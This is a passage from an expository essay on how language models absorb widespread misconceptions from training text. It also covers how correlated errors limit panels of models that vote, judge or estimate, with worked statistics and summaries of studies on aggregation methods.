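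Those who write a lot also count for more. In DCLM, a large corpus of filtered web pages, the 0.2% of websites with the most pages supply 41.6% of the text, and the top 2% supply 65.1%, according to Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. We can estimate what this does to the effective number of votes. If independent source *i* has a share *w*ᵢ of the total weight, the variance of the weighted vote is *pq* Σ *w*ᵢ², so

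effective number = 1/Σ *w*ᵢ².

Suppose each of *N* websites held one opinion on every question. Even if websites were equally large within the top 0.2%, within the next 1.8% and within the rest, the sum would be

Σ *w*ᵢ² = (0.416²/0.002 + 0.235²/0.018 + 0.349²/0.98)/*N* ≈ 90/*N*.

Because websites differ in size, counting each as one vote would overstate the number of effective votes about ninetyfold. A million websites would still provide about 11,000 effective votes, which is plenty if they are independent. But a correlation of only 0.01 between the errors of equally weighted sources would leave at most 100 effective votes, so the unequal size of websites matters less than whether their errors have common causes.

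Counting websites is also a poor way to count independent writers. Thousands of people write Wikipedia and correct each other, whereas some sites mostly copy from others. Suppose 30 people write independently about a question, and 18 are right while 12 share a misconception. If seven other sites copy one of the wrong pages, the misconception leads by 19 to 18 without any new evidence. Developers usually try to remove duplicates, but a page that retells a claim in new words contains no copied text to detect. Removing every page that makes the same claim would also delete independent confirmations. Writers who never copied each other may still have used the same textbook, so even a perfect count of original pages could overstate the number of independent sources.

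However, people who know a subject tend to write about it more. Abreu and colleagues studied this skill selection with simulated experts.

Corrections are harder to count because an article that debunks the knuckle myth usually states it first, perhaps after the words "many people believe that". A model that predicts this text well will correctly learn that the myth follows those words and that a denial comes next. But it may also learn to associate "knuckles" with "arthritis", because the two words still occur together.

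Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found a similar effect under controlled conditions. They gave famous people made-up aliases and trained a model on questions and answers about them. Some aliases also came with a false statement about whom they stood for, always marked with the same random string of letters. The model did slightly worse on questions about those people than on questions about people for whom it had seen no such statement, although it could have learned to ignore everything with that mark. The researchers suggest that the model linked the names just because they appeared next to each other. The mark was much less explicit than "this is a myth", so a written correction may work better.

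### Guessing who is writing

A model doesn't have to give every writer the same weight in every context. To predict the next word, it helps to work out what kind of text this is. If *c* stands for the words so far, and *G* for a group of writers with similar habits, a model that learns this well gives answer *y* with probability

P(*y* | *c*) = Σ P(*G* | *c*) · P(*y* | *G*, *c*), summed over the groups.

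Suppose 30% of writers are careful and 70% casual, and that 80% of the careful ones but only 20% of the casual ones are right about a yes-or-no question. If every writer's answer counts equally, the right answer gets 38% of the vote and loses. Now suppose the question comes in a formal style that careful writers use 60% of the time and casual ones 10%. The chance that the writer is careful rises from 30% to 72%, and the right answer wins with 63%, even though the text about the question is the same.

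Joshi, Rando and colleagues propose in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) that models learn a "truthful persona", a cluster of writers who tend to be right and share features such as style. They tested this with Alpaca, an early chatbot. A simple classifier could predict better than chance whether Alpaca's answer to a question would be true, using the model's internal activity after it had read the question but before it answered.

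They also trained Alpaca on questions from TruthfulQA and tested it on unrelated ones. Learning that blood type does not affect personality gives no information about the climate, so any improvement would have to come from something more general.

| Extra training | TruthfulQA, graded by a model | TruthfulQA, graded by people | Another set of misconceptions, graded by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
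| True answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| False answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| Ordinary trivia | 24% | 15% | 45% |

Training on a fifth of the questions was enough to get the full benefit, which suggests that training mostly brought out something the model had already learned. But on the second set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score by only five points, well within the margin of error of about ten. Part of the large gain on TruthfulQA may come from learning to start answers with "No", which Joshi and colleagues note is often the right answer there.

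Guessing the writer uses information that a count of answers to one question discards, which is who agrees with whom on other questions. It adds no new facts, but it can make the model more accurate than a flat vote could be. It won't help if most of the careful writers also believe the myth.

A pattern of agreement also doesn't show which group is right. Joshi and colleagues trained a small network on equations from simulated agents. Each arithmetic symbol had two possible meanings, and some agents usually used one while others usually used the other. The network could represent truthfulness only if the truthful agents formed a group. But the researchers had picked at random which meaning counted as true, so nothing in the equations marked one group as the truthful one. Real text probably contains more clues, for example because true claims have to fit with many other observations. Without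 such clues, a model needs at least a few answers that somebody has checked, which the experiment with Alpaca provided.

### Labels for sources

Developers can also tell the model where a text comes from. Gao and colleagues put the name of the website in front of each page for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the average score of a normally trained one that had seen 50% more text.

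With source labels, the model's score on TruthfulQA rose from 35.2% to 38.5%. Selecting better pages or adding more text each gave 37.8%, so the gain is modest. Each method was also trained only once, and with 817 questions or fewer, chance alone typically moves a score by almost two points. This is too little evidence to conclude that source labels cure misconceptions.

The more interesting finding is that random strings in place of the names worked equally well on average over ten tests. The model apparently didn't need to recognise Wikipedia, only to know which pages belonged together. Gao and colleagues suggest that it may learn by itself which groups of pages are useful, or may just organise what it has read better without any notion of quality. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) fits with this, since full web addresses sped up training but scores for the quality of each page did not.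 (It also found no benefit from topic labels, whereas Gao and colleagues did with more detailed ones.)

After such training, a user can choose which kind of source the model's answers resemble. The model of Gao and colleagues got 60.9% of a set of common-sense questions right when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, but 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Labels can also make models worse at some tasks. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse at inferring the hidden context of a short prompt, though not of a long one. This may matter for one-line questions like the one about knuckles.

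A label adds information if the page doesn't already reveal its origin, but that information is about the vote, not about knuckles themselves. To use it, the model must still learn which sources to trust. Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed that ordinary training can teach this to some extent. In their experiment, another random string marked statements that always agreed with the questions and answers. When the model later read new statements with one mark or the other, it absorbed more from those whose mark had been reliable before. The effect was small but clear, and stronger in larger models. In one of the tests, the model learned even more from statements with a mark it had never seen, a result the researchers could not explain.

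This mechanism can fail when misconceptions are widespread. The model weighted a source by how well it agreed with other training text, which the experimenters had made sure was right. On the web, a source that repeats a popular misconception also agrees with other text, so it would look more reliable than a lone specialist who contradicts it, at least on that subject. The specialist can gain trust only on questions where most other writers are right.

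### Answers checked from outside

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further by rewarding some answers over others. In one common form of this training, the ideal result is a model that gives answer *y* with probability proportional to

*M*(*y*) · e^(*r*(*y*)/β),

where *M*(*y*) is its probability before, *r*(*y*) is the average reward, and β controls how far the model may move from its old answers. Suppose the misconception starts with 55% and the right answer with 40%. If checkers approve the right answer 90% of the time and the misconception 30% of the time, and β is 0.1, the right answer ends up about 400 × 40/55, or nearly 300, times as likely as the misconception. If the checkers believe the misconception and the two approval rates are reversed, it ends up more than 500 times as likely as the truth.

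The usefulness of the reward depends on what the checkers know. People who grade from memory mostly add votes like those the model has already learned, with the same misconceptions. People who look things up can do much better, as the participant in TruthfulQA did. Their judgments may add no claim that is missing from the training text, but they show which of the conflicting claims to favor, which a count of the claims can't do.

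When a computer runs a piece of code or checks each step of a proof, the result doesn't depend on how many writers would have expected it. This makes it entirely fresh evidence, which can correct a mistake that every writer makes. But these checks work only for some questions. No program can check whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and it isn't obvious that a model trained to write correct code will become more sceptical of medical folklore.

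Later training seems to reduce misconceptions in models' answers. Lin, Chua and Evans report that chatbots score substantially higher on TruthfulQA than base models that do equally well on general tests of knowledge and mathematics. The comparison doesn't show which part of the later training helped.

### Trusted sources or corrected mistakes

The progress since 2021 may have come from models learning which sources are reliable, in which case they should also reject misconceptions that no developer has thought of. Or developers may have corrected the models only on well-known misconceptions, in which case the models will go on repeating the rest.

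The improvement in base models is some reason for trust, because nobody had rewarded those models for correct answers. But their training text has also changed. Developers select pages more carefully, and newer text may include TruthfulQA itself and articles that discuss its questions, so a base model could have learned the corrections from them.

The gap between chatbots and base models is just as ambiguous. Training chatbots on lists of myths could produce it, but so could a general reward for accuracy that made them answer more like careful writers.

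The experiment with Alpaca comes closest to distinguishing a general change from a narrow one, because its test questions were unrelated to the training questions. The large gain on TruthfulQA suggests a general change, but the gain on the other misconceptions was small and uncertain, which suggests a narrow one. Training on false answers lowered the score on this second set from 54% to 31%. Training can therefore change something general about a model's truthfulness, though in this experiment it was easier to reduce truthfulness than to improve it. Alpaca is also a weak model by current standards, and a stronger one may represent more accurately who tends to be right.

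None of these results settles the matter. A better test would use a model whose training text is public. Researchers could pick questions at random, count how many pages support each answer, and keep the questions where more pages support a wrong answer than the right one. They would then remove any question that appears in the later training or in a published list of myths. If the model still answers many of the remaining questions correctly, and does so mainly where sources that are accurate on other questions disagree with the majority, it has learned which sources to trust. If it gives the majority answer on these questions and departs from the majority only on well-known myths, developers have corrected it one myth at a time.

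## Correlated errors among deployed language models

Language models trained on much the same text may learn the same popular misconceptions from it. This matters to anyone who checks one chatbot's answer against another's, and to developers who take the most common answer from several models or have a panel of models grade another model's work.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures shared mistakes instead of overall agreement, using models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, the paper reports how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

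| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both err | Agreement if wrong options were equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 0.42 | 0.127 |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The figures in the last column differ because questions on Helm have four options and most of those on Hugging Face have ten. Models from the same company agreed more often than models from different companies. But Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

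More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. This may be due to the questions they miss rather than to strong models becoming more alike. Weak models miss many easy questions by guessing, so their wrong answers vary. The few questions that two strong models both miss are more likely to have a very tempting wrong option or a wrong answer key.

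The rates in the last column also hold only if all wrong options are equally tempting, which is rarely true of a well-written test. If one wrong option on each Helm question attracted 75% of the errors and the other two attracted 12.5% each, two models that err independently would choose the same wrong option 59% of the time, almost exactly the observed rate of 0.60. People answering independently might do the same, so the observed rate doesn't show that models share a weakness that people lack.

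The reason a wrong option is popular doesn't affect the outcome of a vote. If one of three wrong options gets 75% of the errors, the right answer needs about 43% of the votes to win, compared with just over 25% if the errors are spread evenly.

Some agreement between models may come from a preference for certain answer letters rather than from knowledge. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the options of multiple-choice questions for 24 models. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in their errors followed the answer's letter instead of its content, but this pattern depended on one very small model. A letter preference matters most when a model is guessing, so it probably doesn't explain why accurate models agree the most.

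Shared mistakes can also do harm where nobody votes. When one model grades others by comparing their answers with its own, it marks a shared mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that such graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. They also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. About 20% of applicants got no interviews when each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, compared with 0.3% if the firms ranked them at random. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, and rejecting them would then have been correct.

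### Nine models as a jury

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how shared errors affect a vote. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. For example, "a musician is performing" follows from "a woman is playing the violin on stage", "the woman is asleep" contradicts it, and "the concert sold out" does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct. The 1,000 pairs included equal numbers with low, medium and high disagreement among the human labellers.

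The average model was right on 67.5% of the pairs, and the majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0%. The mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Using models from different companies helped little, since the three most correlated pairs of models were all made up of models from different companies.

Kohli also estimated how well the vote would have done if the models had erred independently. The estimate took three steps:

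- Sort the pairs into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed.
- For each model and group, record how often the model gives each label when a particular label is correct.
- For each pair, draw a label for every model at random from these frequencies, independently of the other models, and take the vote. Repeat this 10,000 times.

This predicts an accuracy of about 94%, 22 points more than the real panel achieved. A simpler calculation also gives about 94%. It assumes nine independent voters who are each right 67.5% of the time and whose errors divide evenly between two wrong labels.

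The nine votes might still be independent once we know the sentences, so correlated errors don't prove that the models influence each other or share a hidden flaw. Ana and Ben's answers were correlated only because they faced the same question, and sentences within one of Kohli's three groups can still differ greatly. Sorting the sentences into those three groups by human disagreement explained only 6.8% of the shortfall, and using ten groups explained 13.5%, so human disagreement is a poor guide to which sentences mislead models.

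Unanimity among the models was much weaker evidence than it would be among independent voters. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. Nine independent voters with the same average accuracy would unanimously choose the right label on about 30 pairs and almost never agree on a wrong one. Sasahara and colleagues call such a shortage of disagreement a "dissent deficit". They caution that easy questions and unequal accuracy can also reduce disagreement, so a researcher has to allow for both before attributing the deficit to correlated errors.

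### The human majority as a standard

The human majority may be the wrong standard for these models. On the pairs that all nine models got wrong, 51% of their wrong labels were "contradiction", although this was the correct label for only 16.5% of all pairs. The models may apply a different idea of what counts as a contradiction, and it isn't obvious that most annotators had the better one.

Kohli's comparison with people has the same problem. Panels of ten people had an effective size of 5.8 votes on this dataset, and 4.8 and 4.0 on two others, whereas the nine models had between 2.2 and 2.5. Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing labels from the hundred that each pair had received. The most common of those hundred labels also defined the right answer, so a large enough human panel would be right on every pair, though the models could still be wrong together on many of them. If the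 majority of a hundred models had defined the right answer instead, the models would probably have looked more independent. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that people's errors are less correlated than models' errors.

Two other results suggest that ambiguous sentences are not the whole explanation. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes. They were worth 2.0 votes on RewardBench, where a judge must pick the better of two answers to a request and the answer key doesn't come from a poll of annotators. The vote was right 92.7% of the time, compared with the 99.5% predicted for independent voters. However, such a key can also be wrong.

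### Accurate judges and flawed keys

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested five small models on a newer version of RewardBench, each with two prompts, and counted these as ten judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten judges were worth 3.51 independent votes. They also tested three much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on 400 of the tasks. These models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.41 votes.

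At face value, more accurate models make a less independent jury. But a flawed answer key can produce the same result, because it marks every judge who knows the right answer as wrong on the same task. Suppose judges err independently on a share *e* of two-answer tasks, and the key is wrong on a share *f*, also at random. Their measured error rate is *e*′ = *e* + *f*(1 − 2*e*), and the measured correlation between two of them is

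*f*(1 − *f*)(1 − 2*e*)² / (*e*′(1 − *e*′)).

If independent judges truly err on 4% of the tasks and 5% of the answer key is wrong, their measured accuracy is 91.4% and the measured correlation between their errors is 0.51. They could therefore look almost as correlated as the three strong models.

Hossain and colleagues randomly reversed up to 10% of the labels to check whether errors in the key affected their results. The correlation among the ten weaker judges rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. This is not very reassuring about the stronger judges, because the factor (1 − 2*e*)² in the formula is 0.85 for a judge who errs 4% of the time but only 0.07 for one who errs 37% of the time, as the weaker judges did on average.

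An error rate of 5% in the key is plausible. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, studied the answers of 114 models to seven tests, including both versions of RewardBench. Stronger models are normally more likely to match the key, but Land and Bikel found 874 items, out of about 19,000, with the opposite pattern. They classed 81% of these items as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. Together, these make up between 6% and 7% of all items. In one case, the answer marked as better in the key included advice to business travellers that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese meetings.

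The audit is itself vulnerable to correlated errors, because Land and Bikel relied on GPT-5.4's summary of several strong models' judgments to decide which items were mislabelled. If strong models share a misconception, they will judge a correct key to be wrong. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on TruthfulQA in 2021, so the same method might have marked many of its correct answers as errors. Land and Bikel also inspected flagged items by hand, and the advice about Japan is plainly wrong, so some of the errors they found are real. It remains unclear how much of the correlation among the three strong models comes from the key.

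Ignoring correlation can lead to false confidence even if the answer key is perfect. When ten judges each compare two systems' answers to 100 requests, they produce 1,000 votes, but the votes on the same request are not independent. Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 requests from one category of RewardBench. Treating all votes as independent produced a statistically significant difference in 79% of the samples, compared with 52% when each request was counted once. In the mathematics category, the two methods almost always led to the same conclusion.

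### A vote against the best model

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote got 84.3% right, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong option.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Each question had four options, so if all 15 models had guessed at random, at least one would have been right on 98.7% of them. The figure is therefore no evidence for Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the models collectively know the answer, which they say no method of combining the votes can recover without outside information.

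Problems with the exam questions caused some of the shared failures. Among the ten hardest questions, two referred to a document that the models had not received, one depended on a recent court ruling, and one included the option "thirty percent (10%)". Such questions probably explain only part of the result, because the vote failed on about 48 questions, and only 27 were so hard that three or fewer models got them right.

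As with panels of doctors, a vote that does worse than the best member can still be the sensible choice when nobody knows which member is best. For every panel in the table, the vote does better than the average member.

| Panel | Average member | Vote | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models, relations between sentences | 67.5% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Hossain and colleagues: three strong models, RewardBench | 92% | 93.3% | about 93% |
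| Manrique and colleagues: fifteen models, Colombian law | 74.6% | 84.3% | 90.5% |

On the Colombian questions, the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and a model picked at random would have scored almost ten points lower than the vote on average. But few people choose completely at random, and a rough idea of which models are strong would be enough to find one of the four that beat the vote.

Identifying the single best model is harder. In Kohli's study, Qwen3-32B was the most accurate on one set of sentences, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate on another set for the same task. A user who chose a model by its score on the first set would have missed Claude, which scored 84.2% on the second set, compared with 77.7% for the vote.

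Other panels have also produced small gains. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that identify who is speaking at city council meetings. They use the same model with different examples or a different stretch of the recording. Individually, they were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have reached 94%, so varying the input removed only part of the overlap in their errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as judges, the best of ten three-judge panels was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. Picking the highest score out of ten could produce a lead this small by chance.

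A majority vote can also do worse than the average member. Hossain and colleagues gave the same three strong models 300 tasks about the safety of chatbot answers. The models matched the answer key 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote matched it only 68% of the time. This can happen when two of the models often make the same error and only the third is right. As with contradictions, the models may have shared a view of safety that differed from the annotators'.

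### Where panels work well

The most favourable results for panels come from mathematics. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compares ways of choosing among twelve solutions that one model, Qwen3-235B, wrote for each problem. Self-consistency takes the most common answer among the twelve. Liu's alternative has models from different companies each solve the problem once, then picks the solution that matches their most common answer.

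| Test | Self-consistency | Panel of different models | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench, olympiad problems | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| GPQA, graduate science | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

The last column shows the score if someone who knew the answer had chosen among the twelve solutions. On AIME 2024, the panel picked a correct solution whenever there was one. That test has only 30 problems, so the improvement is from 11 problems to 17.

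To check whether the panel won because its other members were better at mathematics than Qwen, Liu compared panels of different models with repeated samples from one model of the same average accuracy. The panels still led by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024. Some scores also look surprisingly low for models this strong, which is a more serious concern. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing alone would score 25%. If something in the setup kept models from finishing their answers, part of the panel's advantage may come from making up for those failures.

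These models' errors were at least as correlated as those in Kohli's study. Liu measured a correlation of 0.47 between models from different companies and 0.68 between samples from one model. The vote still worked well because models that fail on the same mathematics problem often give different wrong numbers. Their errors are correlated, but they don't share a misconception. The same was true of the sixty people who gave scattered wrong names for the author of the Sherlock Holmes stories.

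Liu derives a formula that separates these two effects. Let *a* be the models' average accuracy, ρ the correlation between their errors, and *s* the probability that a model that errs gives the most popular wrong answer. If difficulty varies between problems in a certain standard way (a beta distribution), the probability that all *M* models give the same wrong answer is

The expression is *s*^*M* × Π ((1 − *a*)*k* + *j*)/(*k* + *j*), where the product runs from *j* = 0 to *M* − 1 and *k* = 1/ρ − 1.

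Four models with an accuracy of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.47 all err 11.4% of the time, compared with 0.8% if they erred independently. All four agree on a wrong answer 0.7% of the time if the most common wrong answer makes up half of all errors, and 7.5% of the time if it makes up nine tenths, even with the same accuracy and correlation.

Across seven tests, predictions of this kind differed from the panel's real accuracy by 2.8 points on average, but by about 10 points on the 2025 AIME.

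Liu also measured how often all four models gave the same wrong answer. This never happened on the AIME problems, but it happened on 0.4% of the MATH-500 problems, 3% of the GPQA questions and 14.3% of the MMLU-Pro questions. All four agreed on 85% of the MATH-500 problems and were right on 99.5% of those, but their unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro. On some GPQA questions, all the models had apparently followed the same textbook convention, such as reporting a quantity in its usual unit.

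Liu attributes the high figure for MMLU-Pro to its ten answer options, which supposedly force wrong answers to coincide. This seems backwards, because more options should make coincidences rarer. Errors in the answer key may explain the figure better, and Land and Bikel list MMLU-Pro among the tests whose mistakes other tests have inherited.

On a yes-or-no question, models that answer wrongly all give the same answer. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that four models all answered the same 172 of 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems incorrectly. No vote among those four models could have corrected these answers.

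Liu concedes that when one model is much stronger than the others, a panel's vote may not beat that model, as with doctors of very unequal skill.

### Many samples from one model

Repeated sampling is simpler than assembling a panel, and it often helps. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) cites earlier work in which voting over several attempts by one model improved its accuracy on reasoning problems. This makes sense if most of the model's errors are occasional slips that lead to different wrong answers. But in Liu's tests, accuracy stopped rising after about eight samples. With 32 samples per problem, one model solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, while a panel of four models, each making one attempt per problem, solved 21.

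To find out why more samples stop helping, Fortuna and Bertalanič studied rough estimates of quantities, such as how much coffee the guests at a conference drink. (These are called Fermi estimates, after the physicist Enrico Fermi.) They put 529 questions to 15 models about 350 times each. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate that is ten times too high has an error of 1 and one that is ten times too low has an error of −1. The error of sample *k* on question *j* is then

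*e*ⱼₖ = μ + *c*ⱼ + *u*ⱼₖ,

where μ is the model's average error over all questions, *c*ⱼ is the extra error that all its samples share on question *j*, and *u*ⱼₖ is the scatter of the individual sample. If *A* is the variance of *c* and *B* the variance of *u*, the average of *N* samples has an expected squared error of

μ² + *A* + *B*/*N*.

As with the guesses of beans in a jar, adding samples shrinks only the last term. Suppose the true answer is 1 million, and a model's estimates centre on 20 million and typically fall within a factor of two of that. If we average the logarithms of thirty estimates and convert back, the result will almost always be between 15 and 26 million, still about twenty times too high.

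The samples met the independence condition almost perfectly. After Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted the error that all samples in the same run shared on a question, the correlation between two samples was between −0.010 and 0.032. Ali likewise found no detectable pattern across questions in independently drawn answers from one model. But for the typical model, the shared error on each question made up 90.6% of the variance. Thirty samples were therefore equivalent to only about 1.1 independent estimates over the whole set of questions, and averaging them reduced the typical model's error by 1.7%. The reduction would have been between 74% and 79% if the errors had been equally likely to fall on either side of the truth on each question.

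For the same reason, making the samples more varied hardly helps. In four of the models, raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1 more than quadrupled the disagreement between samples but changed the error of the pooled estimate by about 1% at most. Letting samples see each other's answers and revise their own didn't help either. Their disagreement fell by 93%, but the error they shared on each question stayed the same.

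Different models shared much of this error too. After the researchers limited the influence of extreme questions, the correlation between two models' average errors on the same question was between 0.60 and 0.69, depending on the method. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which biased their estimates towards one or two million. This tendency explained only about 17% of the error that a typical model's samples shared, so the models must also have had more specific mistakes in common. Errors in the answer key were not the main cause here. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of the answers as possibly wrong, and excluding those questions changed the models' average errors by only about 5%.

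A team of five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams that each sampled only one of those models repeatedly. But none of 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model.

These results come from fairly small models with their reasoning modes switched off, so they may not hold for the strongest current models. Repeated sampling can also help much more when scatter makes up more of the error. On 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, it reduced one model's error by 21.7%.

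### Pooled forecasts

Averaging probabilities has a guarantee that majority voting lacks. Suppose several models give probabilities *x*ᵢ that an event will happen, and let *y* be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If *x̄* is the average forecast, then

(*x̄* − *y*)² = average of (*xᵢ* − *y*)² − average of (*xᵢ* − *x̄*)².

The last term can't be negative, so the squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the average squared error of the individual forecasts. This holds on every question, however correlated the models' errors are. It also holds for averages of other estimates, including those measured in powers of ten.

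The squared error of an averaged forecast is lower than the models' average squared error by the variance of their forecasts, so averaging similar forecasts helps little. If three models give probabilities of 60%, 70% and 80% and the event happens, their average squared error is 0.097 and the averaged forecast's is 0.090. With probabilities of 40%, 70% and 100%, the averaged forecast would be the same, but the average squared error would be 0.150. According to Fortuna and Bertalanič, research on combining economic forecasts had established by 1986 that correlated errors limit the benefit of averaging.

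## Tests of methods for finding the truth when most sources err

If most sources share a mistake, adding more of them or averaging their answers won't correct it. But we usually have more information than the votes on one question. The same sources may have answered other questions, they may know how other people tend to answer, and they can often give reasons. Researchers have tried to use each of these to find the right answer when the majority is wrong.

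### Estimating reliability from agreement

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published an algorithm that estimates how reliable each source is without an answer key. It requires sources that have all answered many of the same questions. In its simplest form, it starts with the majority's answers as provisional answers and then alternates between two steps:

- Estimate each source's accuracy from how often it agrees with the provisional answers.
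- Replace the provisional answers with the results of a weighted vote, using log-odds weights based on those estimates.

It stops when the answers no longer change. For example, suppose the earlier group of five answers a very large number of yes-or-no questions. The two experts are each right 90% of the time, the other three members are each right 60% of the time, and all five err independently.

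| Round | Estimate for each expert | Estimate for each other member | Accuracy of the pooled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | | | 87.7% |
| 1 | 85.6% | 68.1% | 92.7% |
| 2 | 91.0% | 62.7% | 92.7% |

After one round, the algorithm has found the best rule for this group without any graded answers. The final estimates are slightly too high because each source's own vote helps determine the provisional answers. The full algorithm keeps a probability for each answer instead of picking one, which removes this error if the sources are independent.

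In another example, the group is made up of two specialists and three laypeople instead. On 60% of the questions, all five are right 90% of the time. On the other 40%, the specialists are still right 90% of the time, but the laypeople share a misconception and are right only 10% of the time. Overall, each layperson is right 58% of the time.

| Round | Estimate for each specialist | Estimate for each layperson | Accuracy of the pooled answers |
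|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | | | 68.5% |
| 1 | 66.9% | 87.9% | 59.4% |
| 2 | 57.6% | 91.0% | 59.4% |

The algorithm rates the laypeople as reliable because they usually agree with the majority, which consists mainly of laypeople. From the first round on, they decide every question, and the pool becomes less accurate than a simple majority vote and much less accurate than either specialist.

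A better algorithm could not avoid this from the votes alone. When yes and no are correct equally often, exactly the same pattern of votes would arise if the laypeople were right 90% of the time on every question and the specialists shared a misconception on 40% of them.

Kohli tried the algorithm on the panel of nine language models. Kohli also compared it with votes weighted by each model's accuracy, measured using the answer key to other questions from the same set.

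| Percentage right | MNLI, relations between sentences | SNLI, relations between sentences | AlphaNLI, the better of two explanations | RewardBench, the better of two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid and Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Accuracy weights | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Best single model | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Prediction for independent votes | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

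Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the actual vote and the prediction for independent votes. Dawid and Skene's algorithm closed the most, on AlphaNLI, but it did worse than a simple majority vote on MNLI.

The result for accuracy weights on MNLI is less informative than it looks, because the models' accuracies ranged only from 64.4% to 71.8%. Any five models therefore outweighed any four, and the weights could change the outcome of a vote only when it was tied, which happened for 11 of the 1,000 sentence pairs. Models whose accuracy differed more would have been a better test.

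Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can get a third independent opinion out of about 2.2 effective votes. This seems too strong. Following the best single model is a weighting scheme that gives every other model zero weight, and it closed between a third and nearly half of the gap on three of the four sets. Those figures are a little too favorable, because Kohli identified the best model on the same questions. A scheme that based weights on the correlations between models closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI. So weights can help, but it is hard to know in advance which ones will.

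### Changing the number of votes required

A panel can also keep equal weights and change the number of votes needed for approval. Li and Hai (2026) study this in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, which covers panels that accept or reject cases, such as computer programs that may contain a bug. Suppose five independent models each approve 90% of good programs and 30% of bad ones.

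| Approvals required | Good programs rejected | Bad programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 16.3% |
| 4 of 5 | 8.1% | 3.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 41.0% | 0.2% |

If good and bad programs are equally common and both errors are equally serious, the panel should require four approvals. If rejecting a good program is four times as serious as accepting a bad one, the panel should require three.

A strict rule gives less protection when errors are correlated. If the five models always voted alike, requiring unanimity would still let through 30% of the bad programs. The correlation may also depend on the true answer. For example, a well-hidden bug might fool every model at once, while the models might wrongly reject good programs for unrelated reasons. Unanimous approval can then suggest that a program is bad, just as unanimous identification by witnesses can suggest that an identity parade was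 biased.

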